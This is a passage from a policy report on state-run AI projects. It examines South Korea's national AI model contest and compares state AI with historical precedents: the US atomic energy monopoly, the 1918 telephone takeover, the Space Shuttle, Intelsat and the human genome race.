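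In the first round, in January 2026, standard tests counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judges for 35 and users' assessments for 25. LG came first in all three parts. NC AI had the lowest total and was eliminated. Naver, the country's largest internet company, scored well enough to continue, but the ministry disqualified it because its model was not Korean enough.

The problem was Naver's vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers a language model can process. Naver had used one from Qwen, including Alibaba's trained weights. Naver replied that it had built the core of the model itself, and that using a good standard component was a sensible engineering choice. The ministry accepted foreign designs, which developers everywhere borrow from one another, but wanted each team to train its own weights from scratch.

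That is a reasonable rule if the aim is to make the country less dependent on foreign companies. A team that can't train an important part of its model would struggle if Alibaba stopped publishing new versions. But critics said the ministry had not made the rule clear enough when the contest began. Naver might have trained its own encoder if it had known that it could lose its place for not doing so.

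The head of another Korean AI company made a more serious accusation against Upstage, claiming that it had adapted a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai instead of training its own. He had found almost identical patterns in a small group of numbers in the two models, called layer normalisation weights. This is weak evidence, because developers usually start all of these numbers at the same value, so unrelated models can have similar patterns. Upstage showed its training records at a public meeting the next day, and its accuser apologised.

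Personal connections also make the result hard to judge. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had run LG AI Research until he joined the government in 2025, and LG won the first round. But the president's senior adviser on AI at the time, Ha Jung-woo, had come from Naver, which the ministry eliminated, so favouritism towards former employers would explain only one of the two results. LG's high score on standard tests is also some evidence that it deserved to win, since officials can influence a test score less easily than a judge's opinion.

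The ministry reopened a place because two teams had been eliminated instead of one. Naver declined to apply again, and in February the place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up. Naver lost its claim on the government's chips but could still train models with its own money and sell them. Disqualification therefore did much less harm than an order to turn off a model would have.

Outsiders could examine far more of South Korea's contest than of the American decisions. The US Department of Energy has not explained how it chose Arcee, and the Commerce Department never published its letter to Anthropic. The South Korean public knew the competitors, the scoring system and the reason for Naver's disqualification, so people could argue about whether the decision was fair. The ministry was also choosing among private companies and had no model of its own in the contest. If it had entered a state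 laboratory, it would have been judging its own competitors, and it could easily have used a vague rule about what counts as Korean to remove them.

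## What does the government monopoly on atomic energy show?

The US government once took part in an industry while also deciding who else could, something South Korea's ministry avoided. For nearly three decades after the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission ran America's nuclear weapons programme and controlled what private companies could do with the same technology. It inherited the plants and staff of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. People on both sides of the argument about state AI cite this history more than any other.

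### Who makes the comparison

Supporters of an exclusive state project usually look to the wartime atomic programme, as the congressional advisers who called for an AGI programme in 2024 did. Charles Jennings, an AI strategist, looked instead to the postwar years, arguing in Politico in 2023 that the United States should "nationalize key parts of AI" under a Humane AI Commission modelled loosely on the Atomic Energy Commission. By June 2026 he wanted something milder, according to Ufberg's *What AI nationalization could really look like*. Companies would keep building and owning their models, but experts would have to approve the most powerful ones before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

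James Erwin, of the free-market group Digital Liberty, draws the opposite lesson in The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*. He argues that the Atomic Energy Commission prioritized weapons over cheap electricity, tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas, and lied about the tests. He says its environmental record had discredited nuclear energy by the 1970s.

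Many researchers doubt that AI is similar enough to nuclear technology for either lesson to hold. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use the comparison and found that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ. For example, it can help identify rules that worked for uranium but would fail for AI.

### The wartime project

The US Army took charge of the bomb programme in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command. The government paid for everything and owned the results, but private organisations did most of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State and charged its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The University of California managed Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

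The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Most of that went on factories, and only about 4% went to Los Alamos. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) puts the total at $27 billion in today's money, so the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend in 2026 would pay for almost two such projects.

Groves had the highest priority for scarce materials. His money came through a secret account hidden even from the vice president (Belfield, 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). He used these advantages to try several methods at once. The project separated uranium in three ways, made plutonium as well, and developed two kinds of bomb. An exclusive project therefore doesn't have to rely on one method if it has enough money and a director willing to waste some of it.

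Britain began serious work on a bomb before the United States did. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work and not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. In a second agreement, in September 1944, they promised full cooperation after the war. Belfield says Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists but had no part in decisions. That slightly understates Britain's position, because Britain had a formal veto over the bomb's use and gave its consent in July 1945, though the Americans owned the factories and in practice made the decisions.

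### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Planning for peacetime control began well before the first atomic test. By 1944, according to EBSCO, officials at the wartime research office had drafted a bill for a twelve-member commission to oversee every plant and experiment that used significant amounts of fissile material. Fissile material, such as plutonium or enriched uranium, can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Congress eventually chose a commission of five civilians, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate.

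The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the new Atomic Energy Commission an almost complete monopoly. All fissile material in the United States became the Commission's property, including any that a private laboratory might make later, though the owner would receive compensation. Only the Commission could own a plant able to produce enough for a bomb. A company needed a licence to use atomic energy, and the Commission could issue one only after sending Congress a report on that use and waiting 90 days.

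The Act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. Anyone who made such an invention had to describe it to the Commission, normally within 60 days, and could apply for an award. The Act created a category of secrets called "restricted data", which covered making weapons, producing fissile material and using it for power. Information fell into this category automatically, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone, and stayed there until the Commission released it. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

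Congress tried to limit the monopoly's harm to others. It told the Commission to support private research and to distribute enough material for independent experiments. Licences could not be exclusive, and the Commission had to refuse any that would help a company build a monopoly. A committee of 18 members of Congress had the right to full and current information about the Commission's work, and neither party could hold more than ten seats. A law for an exclusive AI project could copy all of these provisions, though few current proposals are as detailed.

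These protections did little for companies that wanted to build power stations, because the Act banned private ownership of reactors. Scientists benefited more, because they could get radioactive materials for medicine and research.

### Shutting out Britain

The Act stopped the United States from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Its secrecy rules also blocked the sharing of weapons information. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, these restrictions caused a serious rift with Britain, which had contributed technology and people to the wartime project. Roosevelt had made agreements with Britain in secret, so most members of Congress didn't know about them.

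The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos remembered a great deal, but the country still had to build its own reactors and plutonium plant while food was rationed. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

In 1958 Congress then changed the law to let the United States share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own, and the United States and Britain signed an agreement that July. Britain qualified because it had shown that it could develop weapons without American help. An ally that had relied on American goodwill would have received much less.

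The United States had a stronger case for excluding Britain than the British government thought. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed bomb designs. His arrest in 1950 ended a round of talks about resuming sharing with Britain. But he had already passed on the secrets by then, and Americans at Los Alamos had also spied for the Soviet Union.

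Exclusion lasted for different lengths of time:

| Who was excluded | What they could not do | Years |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | Own a power reactor | 1946–1954 |
| Britain | Receive American weapon designs | 1946–1958 |
| American companies | Own fissile material | 1946–1964 |
| American uranium miners | Sell to anyone but the Commission | 1947–1966 |

American secrecy was aimed mainly at the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949. Britain did not receive American designs until 1958.

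The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models also treated allies the same as enemies, although it lasted only 18 days. Allies have more bargaining power over AI than Britain had over the bomb. Belfield points out that the machines and factories needed to make advanced chips are mostly in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. If Washington shut these countries out of its project, they could in theory start their own and keep the chips for it. He doubts they would, because the Asian allies depend on the United States for protection against China, but the possibility gives them some bargaining power.

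In 1946, the United States also proposed ending its own monopoly through the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have taken over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that attributes the refusal to a Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes sharing AI's benefits with countries that give up their own superintelligence projects. That offer would probably meet the same suspicion, since the United States would keep its own project.

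### Whether the monopoly delayed nuclear power

Weapons came first, as Erwin says. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, an official history, report that the United States devoted nearly all its atomic resources to defence between 1946 and 1952. An experimental reactor in Idaho produced a little electricity in December 1951, but Congress found no serious civilian project when it looked for one in 1954.

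It is less clear that private companies would have done better. Uranium was scarce, and the military would have wanted it whoever owned the reactors. President Eisenhower supported private nuclear power. In a February 1954 message to Congress, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*, he argued that the "enterprise, initiative, and competitive spirit" of private groups would achieve the most at the lowest public cost. But he doubted that companies would build reactors without large subsidies. Secrecy also offered less protection by then. *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953.

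The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors and see much of the secret information about them, while the government kept ownership of the fuel. Companies were slow to enter the industry. The government owned the reactor at the first large plant, in Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and the navy's reactor team supervised it. For later plants, the Atomic Energy Commission lent companies fuel and helped pay for research. In 1957 Congress agreed to cover up to $500 million of damage from an accident beyond what private insurance would pay, because manufacturers demanded it. Even in 1962 the Commission said nuclear power was only on the threshold of competing with coal and oil.

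Some critics in the 1950s complained that the government was doing too little. Senator Estes Kefauver said that the United States had "fallen woefully behind" the Soviet Union, Britain and France because Eisenhower insisted on leaving commercial power to private industry. A bill requiring the Commission to build six large plants passed the Senate but failed in the House by only twelve votes. Britain's state-run programme opened a power station at Calder Hall in 1956, more than a year before Shippingport. Calder Hall also made plutonium for bombs, so it wasn't a purely civilian success, but it counts against the idea that state ownership slowed the Americans down.

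Erwin also suggests that civilian reactors could have brought the price of electricity close to zero. This is very unlikely, because most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant.

We can therefore fairly blame the monopoly for a delay of a few years. Before 1954, companies couldn't own a reactor or see enough secret information to judge whether they wanted one, though some were interested. AI companies would lose far more in the same period, since they already have products and customers.

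### Favouritism and dissent under the Commission

The Commission's critics also accused it of playing favourites. In 1954 it planned to buy electricity from a group of private companies that would build a coal-fired plant on the Mississippi. This would have replaced power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility that many Republicans disliked. Holl and colleagues report that Democrats in Congress suspected the administration of using the Commission to undermine the Authority. The administration cancelled the contract the next year. The alleged favouritism was towards private companies at the expense of a public body, so a state agency's purchasing power can help whichever side the politicians in charge prefer.

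The treatment of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, is more worrying. In 1949, as chairman of the Commission's scientific advisers, he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Commission took away his security clearance, citing his character and his past communist associations, most of which the government had known about when it hired him. The Nuclear Museum traces the investigations of Oppenheimer and other scientists to the strict security rules that Congress added to the 1946 Act. Without a clearance, he couldn't do secret nuclear work for anyone in the country, whereas in a field with many employers he could have taken his objections and his expertise elsewhere.

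An AI researcher who objected to an exclusive project's plans would be in much the same position. Security vetting is necessary if the project holds dangerous secrets, but it also gives the director an easy way to remove critics.

### Promoter and regulator

The 1954 Act required the Commission to encourage private nuclear power and to make sure it was safe. These duties soon conflicted. A group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit, and the Commission had agreed to support it. In June 1956 the Commission's own safety advisers said there wasn't enough evidence that the reactor could operate safely on that site. The Commission refused to publish their report and issued a construction permit in August. Trade unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the Commission. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody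 was hurt.

The accident doesn't prove that the permit was a mistake, since the advisers had asked for more evidence and not predicted this failure. Hiding their report was harder to defend than granting the permit. A regulator with no programme to promote would have had less reason to hide the report.

Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. It gave research and weapons to one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to *United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Jennings's current proposal looks more like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission than like his original model.

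The separation has weakened recently. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes orders from 2025 that put the regulator's rulemaking under White House supervision and set shorter deadlines for licences. The orders also required it to consult the defence and energy departments about radiation limits. AI Now, which is critical of the AI industry, objects that both departments want AI to advance quickly, which requires electricity for data centres. A future president could weaken an independent AI regulator in the same way.

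A government that owned a frontier model and licensed private ones would have a worse conflict of interest than the Atomic Energy Commission did. The Commission wanted the power companies it licensed to succeed because their success counted as its own, whereas a state AI laboratory would gain customers if private AI companies failed.

### Where AI resembles atomic energy

Groves had a clear goal. Physicists knew in 1942 roughly what a bomb would require, and the test explosion in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 left no doubt that it worked. AGI has no such test. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) argues that a crash programme makes sense only once researchers understand the remaining steps well enough to plan them. Martin and Halina recount that in 2018 Ron Brachman, a former official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said a Manhattan Project was probably necessary to give an AI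 system the competence of a three-year-old. Companies have since built models that write software and prove theorems without a Manhattan Project.

Supporters can reply that AI developers now have a rough plan, which is to use more compute, and that governments are good at buying things in large quantities. But much of a developer's compute goes to experiments whose results nobody can predict. An unclear goal also makes an exclusive project harder to end, because its leaders can always say that the important part is still to come. Even a clear goal doesn't guarantee that exclusivity will end soon after the goal is met. Congress didn't let private companies own power reactors until nine years after the bomb worked.

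The comparison favours a state project more on materials. The government could control atomic energy because nobody could build a bomb without fissile material, which required enormous plants. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck. Belfield notes that each of the civilian goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A government that controlled those companies' output could prevent a rival from starting a training run.

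But each bomb uses up its plutonium, so a country that wants ten bombs needs ten times as much, whereas a thief can copy a model file as often as he likes. Running the copies still takes chips, though far fewer than training did, so control over chips limits who can create a frontier model much more than it limits who can use a stolen one. Hardly anyone in 1946 had another use for plutonium, but chips have many ordinary uses, and a government that claimed them all would disrupt businesses that had nothing to do with frontier AI.

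The government was also the only legitimate customer for atomic bombs, so no legitimate buyer lost out when it banned private ones. AI, like electricity, has uses in almost every business. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) consider the Manhattan Project too "narrowly focused" to be a good model for AGI. Hospitals and schools would lose tools they already use if an AI project reserved nearly everything for defence, as the Atomic Energy Commission did until 1952. This is a strong reason against an exclusive project, but not against a state laboratory that builds only military systems while companies serve everyone else.

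In 1946 there was almost no private nuclear industry to take over, because the government had paid for the plants. The Act mainly stopped companies from starting something new. Frontier AI, by contrast, already has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, according to Cheng and Katzke. An exclusive government project would have to close or absorb successful companies. But those companies would also be useful contractors, since they have more experience with AI than DuPont had with reactors in 1942.

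Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, thinks the comparison between AI and fission "breaks down rather quickly", but he sees a use for the institutions that the Manhattan Project left behind. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) traces today's Department of Energy back to the wartime project. The department's weapons laboratories are one useful precedent because they show that a state monopoly can include some competition. The government opened a second laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos. Both still operate, though they answer to the same department.

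Supporters most want to copy the atomic model's secrecy, but it did not work very well. In research that Hatz describes, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, concludes from the Soviet spying that rivals would stay close behind an AI project even if its security matched that of Los Alamos, leaving little time for safety work. Other researchers in Hatz's review argue that secrecy also makes an organisation's own decisions worse, because fewer people can point out mistakes.

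Model weights may be easier to protect than bomb designs in one way, since Fuchs could carry the important ideas in his head and nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. Training methods are more like those ideas. A government could make them secret by law, as the US government did with restricted data, but it would have to silence people who had never worked for it. The US government tried this in 1979 with The Progressive, a magazine that had pieced together an article about the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for months, until others published similar information and the government dropped the case.

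## What do the telephone, space and genome programmes show?

The telephone was already a large private business when the US government took over the country's telephone and telegraph systems in 1918, as frontier AI is today and atomic energy was not in 1946. Spaceflight and the race to read the human genome also involved both public and private efforts. People debating government-run AI cite telecommunications and spaceflight, but usually only in general terms. This report also compares AI with the 1918 takeover, the Space Shuttle's dominance of American launches and the genome race, which none of them seems to have done.

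### A year of government telephones

The Bell company had a near-monopoly on the American telephone business until its main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then started up. According to *Unnatural Monopoly* (Thierer, 1994), the number of telephones per 1,000 Americans rose from about 5 in 1895 to 82 in 1910, while the average return on investment at AT&T, Bell's parent company, fell from 46% to 8%. By 1907 independents had about half the market.

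Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president that year, wanted a single national system and began buying competitors. The government considered an antitrust case, which AT&T avoided in December 1913 by promising to sell its shares in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and connect the independents to its long-distance lines. Historians call this promise the Kingsbury Commitment, after the AT&T vice president who helped negotiate it.

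Postmaster General Albert Burleson wanted the Post Office to run the telephones, as government agencies did in most of Europe, and he got his opportunity during the First World War. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) recounts how Congress gave the president the power to take over the telephones. The House committee heard only three witnesses, all officials who already favoured permanent government ownership, and the House passed the bill by 222 votes to 4. Supporters described the power as a precaution, and President Wilson gave assurances that he would use it only if telegraph workers went on strike. He used it six days after signing the law, and the government took control at the end of July 1918.

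The Post Office had never run a telephone network, so Burleson left the companies' managers in their jobs and came to treat Vail as a confidential adviser. From January 1919 a board of four industry executives, two of them from AT&T, ran the whole system. The contract was generous to AT&T, because the government maintained its dividend of $8 a share, paid its taxes and bore the risk of any loss. The takeover gave the largest private company nearly guaranteed profits and more influence over its competitors.

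Burleson raised telephone prices, though many supporters of public ownership had expected them to fall because the government didn't need a profit. In August 1918 he introduced installation charges of $5 to $15, which AT&T had long wanted, though he cut them to $3.50 in November. He raised long-distance rates by 20% in January 1919, with large discounts for late-night calls, and approved higher local rates in March. The increases came to about $50 million, of which Thierer says $42 million went to AT&T. Courts in ten states blocked some of the increases until the Supreme Court ruled for the government.

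Thierer thinks AT&T did very well out of this, and says the government also paid it $13 million for losses that were not evident. Janson and Yoo believe the losses were real, and report that AT&T accepted $9 million of the $13 million it was due. AT&T's payroll had grown from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and the price of copper had at one point doubled. Those figures come from an AT&T vice president who was asking Congress for help with rates, but prices were rising across the country, so a 20% rate increase doesn't look excessive. AT&T's main advantage was that taxpayers covered the shortfall until the higher rates took effect.

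### Whether the takeover rebuilt the Bell monopoly

Burleson disliked competition between telephone companies as much as Vail did. A week after the takeover, he announced that government control would bring competing systems together wherever possible. He then ordered companies to speed up mergers they had already planned, and asked Kingsbury and the president of an independent company to negotiate more. He approved 34 mergers in all. When the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its transatlantic cables with those of Western Union, its chief competitor, Burleson put Western Union in charge of them, a month after the fighting in Europe had ended.

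Bell's market share had fallen below half by 1907 but reached 80% by 1934. Janson and Yoo consider Burleson's policy a major and neglected cause. Their best evidence is that the number of lines Bell bought fell for three years after the Kingsbury Commitment, jumped in 1918 and dropped again after the government returned the system.

The takeover probably mattered less than they think. Bell's purchases had already risen in 1917, because independents that found it expensive to compete with Bell had proposed dividing up territory instead. In 1918 Bell bought fewer than 175,000 lines, less than 3% of the six million telephones that Americans already had in 1907. A small purchase could end competition in one city, but one year of purchases on this scale can't explain most of the growth in Bell's share. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law, again with the independents'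 support. Many state regulators also refused to let a second company into an area that already had one.

Thierer thinks rate regulation did much more than the takeover to end competition, though the two were connected. Under Burleson the government set uniform long-distance rates based on average costs, and state regulators later averaged local rates in a similar way. Suppose it costs $1 a month to serve a customer in town and $3 to serve one on a farm, and the regulator makes the company charge everyone $2. A newcomer would lose money serving farms at that price. It could undercut the company in town, but then the company would lose the income that covers its losses on the farms. A regulator that has promised everyone affordable service therefore has a reason to protect the company's monopoly.

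The costs may have looked different in 1919, when Wisconsin's chief regulator told Congress that local service cost more in cities, which needed more exchanges, and that a uniform rate could hurt rural customers. But the reasoning applies to any public AI service that charges everyone the same price when some users cost much more to serve.

### Telephone history as an argument about AI

In a 2026 essay, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank where Thierer now works, uses the history of telecommunications, though not the 1918 takeover, to oppose every form of state ownership of AI, including small shareholdings. It argues that officials would have to decide which companies and technical methods deserved support, and that companies would then put their effort into pleasing officials. Like Thierer in 1994, it quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that a regulator responsible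 for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the companies it already regulates. In the late 1970s Kahn joined the federal board that controlled airline fares and routes, and decided that the best remedy was to abolish it.

The telephone history supports Kahn's point well, but it is more about regulation than ownership. The government ran the wires for only a year. Bell was a private company before and afterwards, and it kept its monopoly until the 1980s largely because regulators controlled prices and entry. This is strong evidence against rules that protect existing AI companies, such as a licence that newcomers can't get, but much weaker evidence against a public option, because Burleson never built a telephone company to compete with Bell. The R Street essay favours general regulations over ownership, but telephone rate rules were also general regulations,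 and they had a popular aim.

Thierer also assumes that competition would have survived if governments had stayed out, and would eventually have brought telephones to everyone, as it did with television. That is hard to know, and the independents were already looking for ways to stop competing with Bell before Burleson took over.

Europe's telephone history is better evidence against state ownership. Janson and Yoo, drawing on earlier research, report that European governments with telegraph systems tried to protect them from the telephone, even where they ran the telephone system too. A government that had spent $5 billion on an AI model might be just as slow to adopt a cheaper method that made the model worthless.

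Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders draw a more favourable lesson. In their August essay on Schneier on Security, they list telecommunications, spaceflight and nuclear power among the fields in which American public laboratories produced "world-shaping innovations". They don't name any, but the strongest telecommunications example is probably the ARPANET, a computer network funded by the Pentagon's research agency from the late 1960s that grew into the internet. Its researchers published their technical standards, so any company could build on them. The transistor is a weaker example because it came from Bell Laboratories, which AT&T owned.

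### One launch vehicle for almost everything

The Moon landings are the most famous success of any public laboratory, but the space programme also produced the Space Shuttle. NASA promised that the reusable Shuttle would be cheaper than single-use rockets. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe it as "all things to all people", since NASA also meant it to carry astronauts, serve as a laboratory and launch satellites of every size. In July 1982 President Reagan's space policy made the Shuttle the country's primary launch system, and the government began to phase out its Delta, Atlas and Titan rockets.

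The policy had an economic logic, because much of the Shuttle's cost stayed the same however often it flew. Suppose staff and facilities cost $2 billion a year and each extra flight costs $65 million, a figure used in the Congressional Budget Office's *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990's* (1986). Each flight would then cost about $148 million at NASA's target of 24 flights a year, but about $287 million at the nine it managed in 1985. Every satellite launched on another rocket made the Shuttle more expensive for the rest, so NASA had a strong reason to want them all. A state AI laboratory would be in a similar position, because training a model costs the same whether one agency uses it or twenty do.

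In *Announcement of United States Government Support for Private Sector Commercial Operations* (1983), Reagan encouraged private companies to take over the old rockets. He offered them the use of government launch sites and promised to treat them all fairly. But NASA would keep selling Shuttle flights to private and foreign customers under its existing price policy until late 1988, and only then try to charge them the full cost.

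Investors' fear of competing with subsidised government launches was a major obstacle for private rocket companies, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Private Launchers Can Ease America's Space Vehicle Crisis*. Heritage was campaigning to get NASA out of the market, but the fear was reasonable. The Shuttle had cost $22 billion to develop, including interest, according to Resources' *Space Transportation Policy*. A private company would have had to recover a sum like that from its customers.

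The Air Force was uneasy about depending on the Shuttle alone. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that in February 1985 the Air Force got permission to buy ten rockets and launch two a year from 1988, but still had to use eight Shuttle flights a year. The White House also wanted a pricing policy that would encourage the Pentagon to choose the Shuttle.

### After the loss of Challenger

The Shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, and NASA didn't fly another Shuttle for more than two and a half years. Military, scientific and commercial satellites had to wait. The government's few remaining rockets couldn't quickly replace the Shuttle, because a Titan and a Delta failed that spring.

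On 15 August 1986, Reagan announced in *Statement on the Building of a Fourth Shuttle Orbiter* that NASA would stop launching private satellites and leave that business to companies. He also ordered a replacement for Challenger. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Orders Shuttle, Limits NASA Mission* pointed out that the change abandoned the original plan for commercial cargo to cover the Shuttle's costs. A directive in December then reserved the Shuttle almost entirely for NASA's own payloads. Logsdon, a historian of space policy, considers the earlier decision to rely on the Shuttle alone a very significant mistake.

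The government also became a customer of the private rocket companies. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Next Step for U.S. Space Policy*, NASA and the Air Force had to give them any payload that didn't need the Shuttle, and NASA had to lease them launch facilities it wasn't using. Companies began launching commercial satellites on Delta rockets in 1989. A later law, *42 USC 14731*, requires the federal government to buy commercial launches, with some exceptions. In December 2008 NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the space station, three months after the company first reached orbit.

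None of these companies succeeded without the state. Taxpayers had paid to develop the Delta, Atlas and Titan rockets, and SpaceX needed NASA's business. Private launch companies struggled earlier because the government sold the same service at a subsidised price and put its own satellites on the Shuttle. If a government moved every agency to its own AI model, it would likewise deprive private labs of an important customer. It would also have no ready replacement if its engineers found a dangerous flaw in the model. Software is usually quicker to repair than a Shuttle, but a tax office or an army could be in serious trouble after a few days without the model.

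The Moon landings didn't shut out competitors, because no company was offering trips to the Moon. They support Schneier and Sanders's case for public laboratories that do work companies neglect. In AI, that work could include some safety research or models of rare diseases, but it would hardly include a general chatbot, which companies already offer.

### Comsat and Intelsat

Communications satellites developed under a different kind of monopoly, which the United States shared with its allies. In July 1962 NASA launched Telstar, an AT&T satellite that relayed live television across the Atlantic. Many in Congress feared that AT&T would dominate space as well. Some senators, including Estes Kefauver, wanted the government to own the satellites because taxpayers had paid for the rockets and much of the research. Congress compromised that August by creating Comsat, a private corporation. Telephone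 and telegraph companies could own up to half of it, and the public could buy the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat, an international satellite consortium that began with eleven countries in August 1964. Members paid for the satellites, shared the income and received votes in proportion to their investment. Comsat started with a 61% share and managed the system, though important decisions needed some support from other members. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into service in 1965 and could carry 240 telephone calls at once. By 1969 the network covered most of the world, and hundreds of millions of people watched the Moon landing over it.

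The United States protected Intelsat from competitors. When France and West Germany asked NASA to launch their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, it agreed only on condition that they wouldn't offer a commercial service. They accepted, but the episode strengthened the French case for a European rocket. That rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979 and won many of the customers NASA had wanted for the Shuttle. Britain had likewise responded to exclusion from American atomic secrets by building its own bomb.

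The American government was much less protective at home. From 1972 the Federal Communications Commission let any qualified company launch satellites for domestic use. Western Union had one in orbit by 1974, and the television channel HBO began to reach cable systems across the country by satellite in 1975. Reagan approved international competition in principle only in 1984, and PanAmSat, the first private competitor, launched its first satellite in 1988. Domestic and international satellites used similar technology, so Intelsat's monopoly probably stopped being necessary soon after Intelsat had shown that the system worked.

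Researchers at Forethought have proposed Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project, because the United States kept the leading role while its partners got a share of the profits and the service. Those terms were much better than what Britain was offered in 1946. But Intelsat's members had a reason to keep competitors out, since competition would have hurt the business they owned. Allied states with shares in an AGI project would have the same reason. Intelsat also failed to win over the Soviet Union, which set up a rival network.

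### The race to read the human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a publicly funded effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA by 2005. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to put new data on an open website within 24 hours, where the previous American rule had allowed six months. The laboratory heads wanted other scientists to use the data immediately, and probably also wanted to discourage companies from patenting genes. A laboratory that broke the rule could expect difficulty getting its next grant.

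In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched Celera, a company that planned to sequence the human genome within three years. The public project brought its deadline forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft before that. It also helped its competitor, because it released new sequences within 24 hours and Celera could download the data and combine them with its own. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued until April 2003.

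Celera didn't share its own data as freely as the public project did. Academics could use it free for non-commercial research, but drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but they paid because, according to Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it."

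In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010, revised and published in 2013), the economist Heidi Williams measured how these restrictions affected later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were for a time available only from Celera. For each gene, she counted scientific publications about its links to diseases and other traits. She also recorded whether scientists had found such a link and whether anyone offered a diagnostic test based on it.

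Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications by 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered tests for 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. If Celera's genes had matched the others' rates, there would have been about 1,400 more publications and tests for about 40 more genes.

This comparison could be misleading, because the public project had deliberately targeted some medically important genes first, so Celera's genes may have been less interesting. Williams therefore also compared each gene with itself before and after the restrictions ended. While the restrictions lasted, a gene had 0.11 fewer publications a year, a drop of about 45% relative to the average. Its chance of having a known link to a trait was 8.3 percentage points lower, a drop of about 22%.

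In another test, she compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project released in 2002 with the 635 it released in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes came out first, so the two groups should have been equally promising. Once they were free, the genes released later attracted a similar number of publications each year, but scientists still knew less about them. Her results are consistent with scientists losing a year of research to the extra year of restriction and never making it up. Across all her tests, she estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and products by roughly 20% to 30%.

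Bargaining problems help explain why companies didn't just buy licences from Celera and why some useful projects never start. Suppose a company spends $10 million developing a test before it negotiates. Celera can then demand most of the profit, because the company has already spent the money. If the company negotiates first, Celera doesn't know what the research will cost and may ask for too much.

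Celera's overall effect could easily have been good, and Williams does not conclude that the world would have been better off without it. Many observers think Celera pushed the public project to move faster. Its restrictions affected 6% of genes for about two years at most, while faster sequencing made all the genes available sooner. Williams suggests that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its data, which would have kept the incentive to compete without the restrictions.

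The genome race supports the case for a public AI laboratory that publishes its work and leaves companies free to compete. Competition from Celera sped up the public project, which in turn limited how long Celera could charge for its data. The public project's rule of releasing data within 24 hours also made favouritism difficult, because nobody could get the data much before anyone else. An exclusive state AI project that kept its methods secret would be more like Celera, despite being public, and researchers couldn't count on a release two years later.

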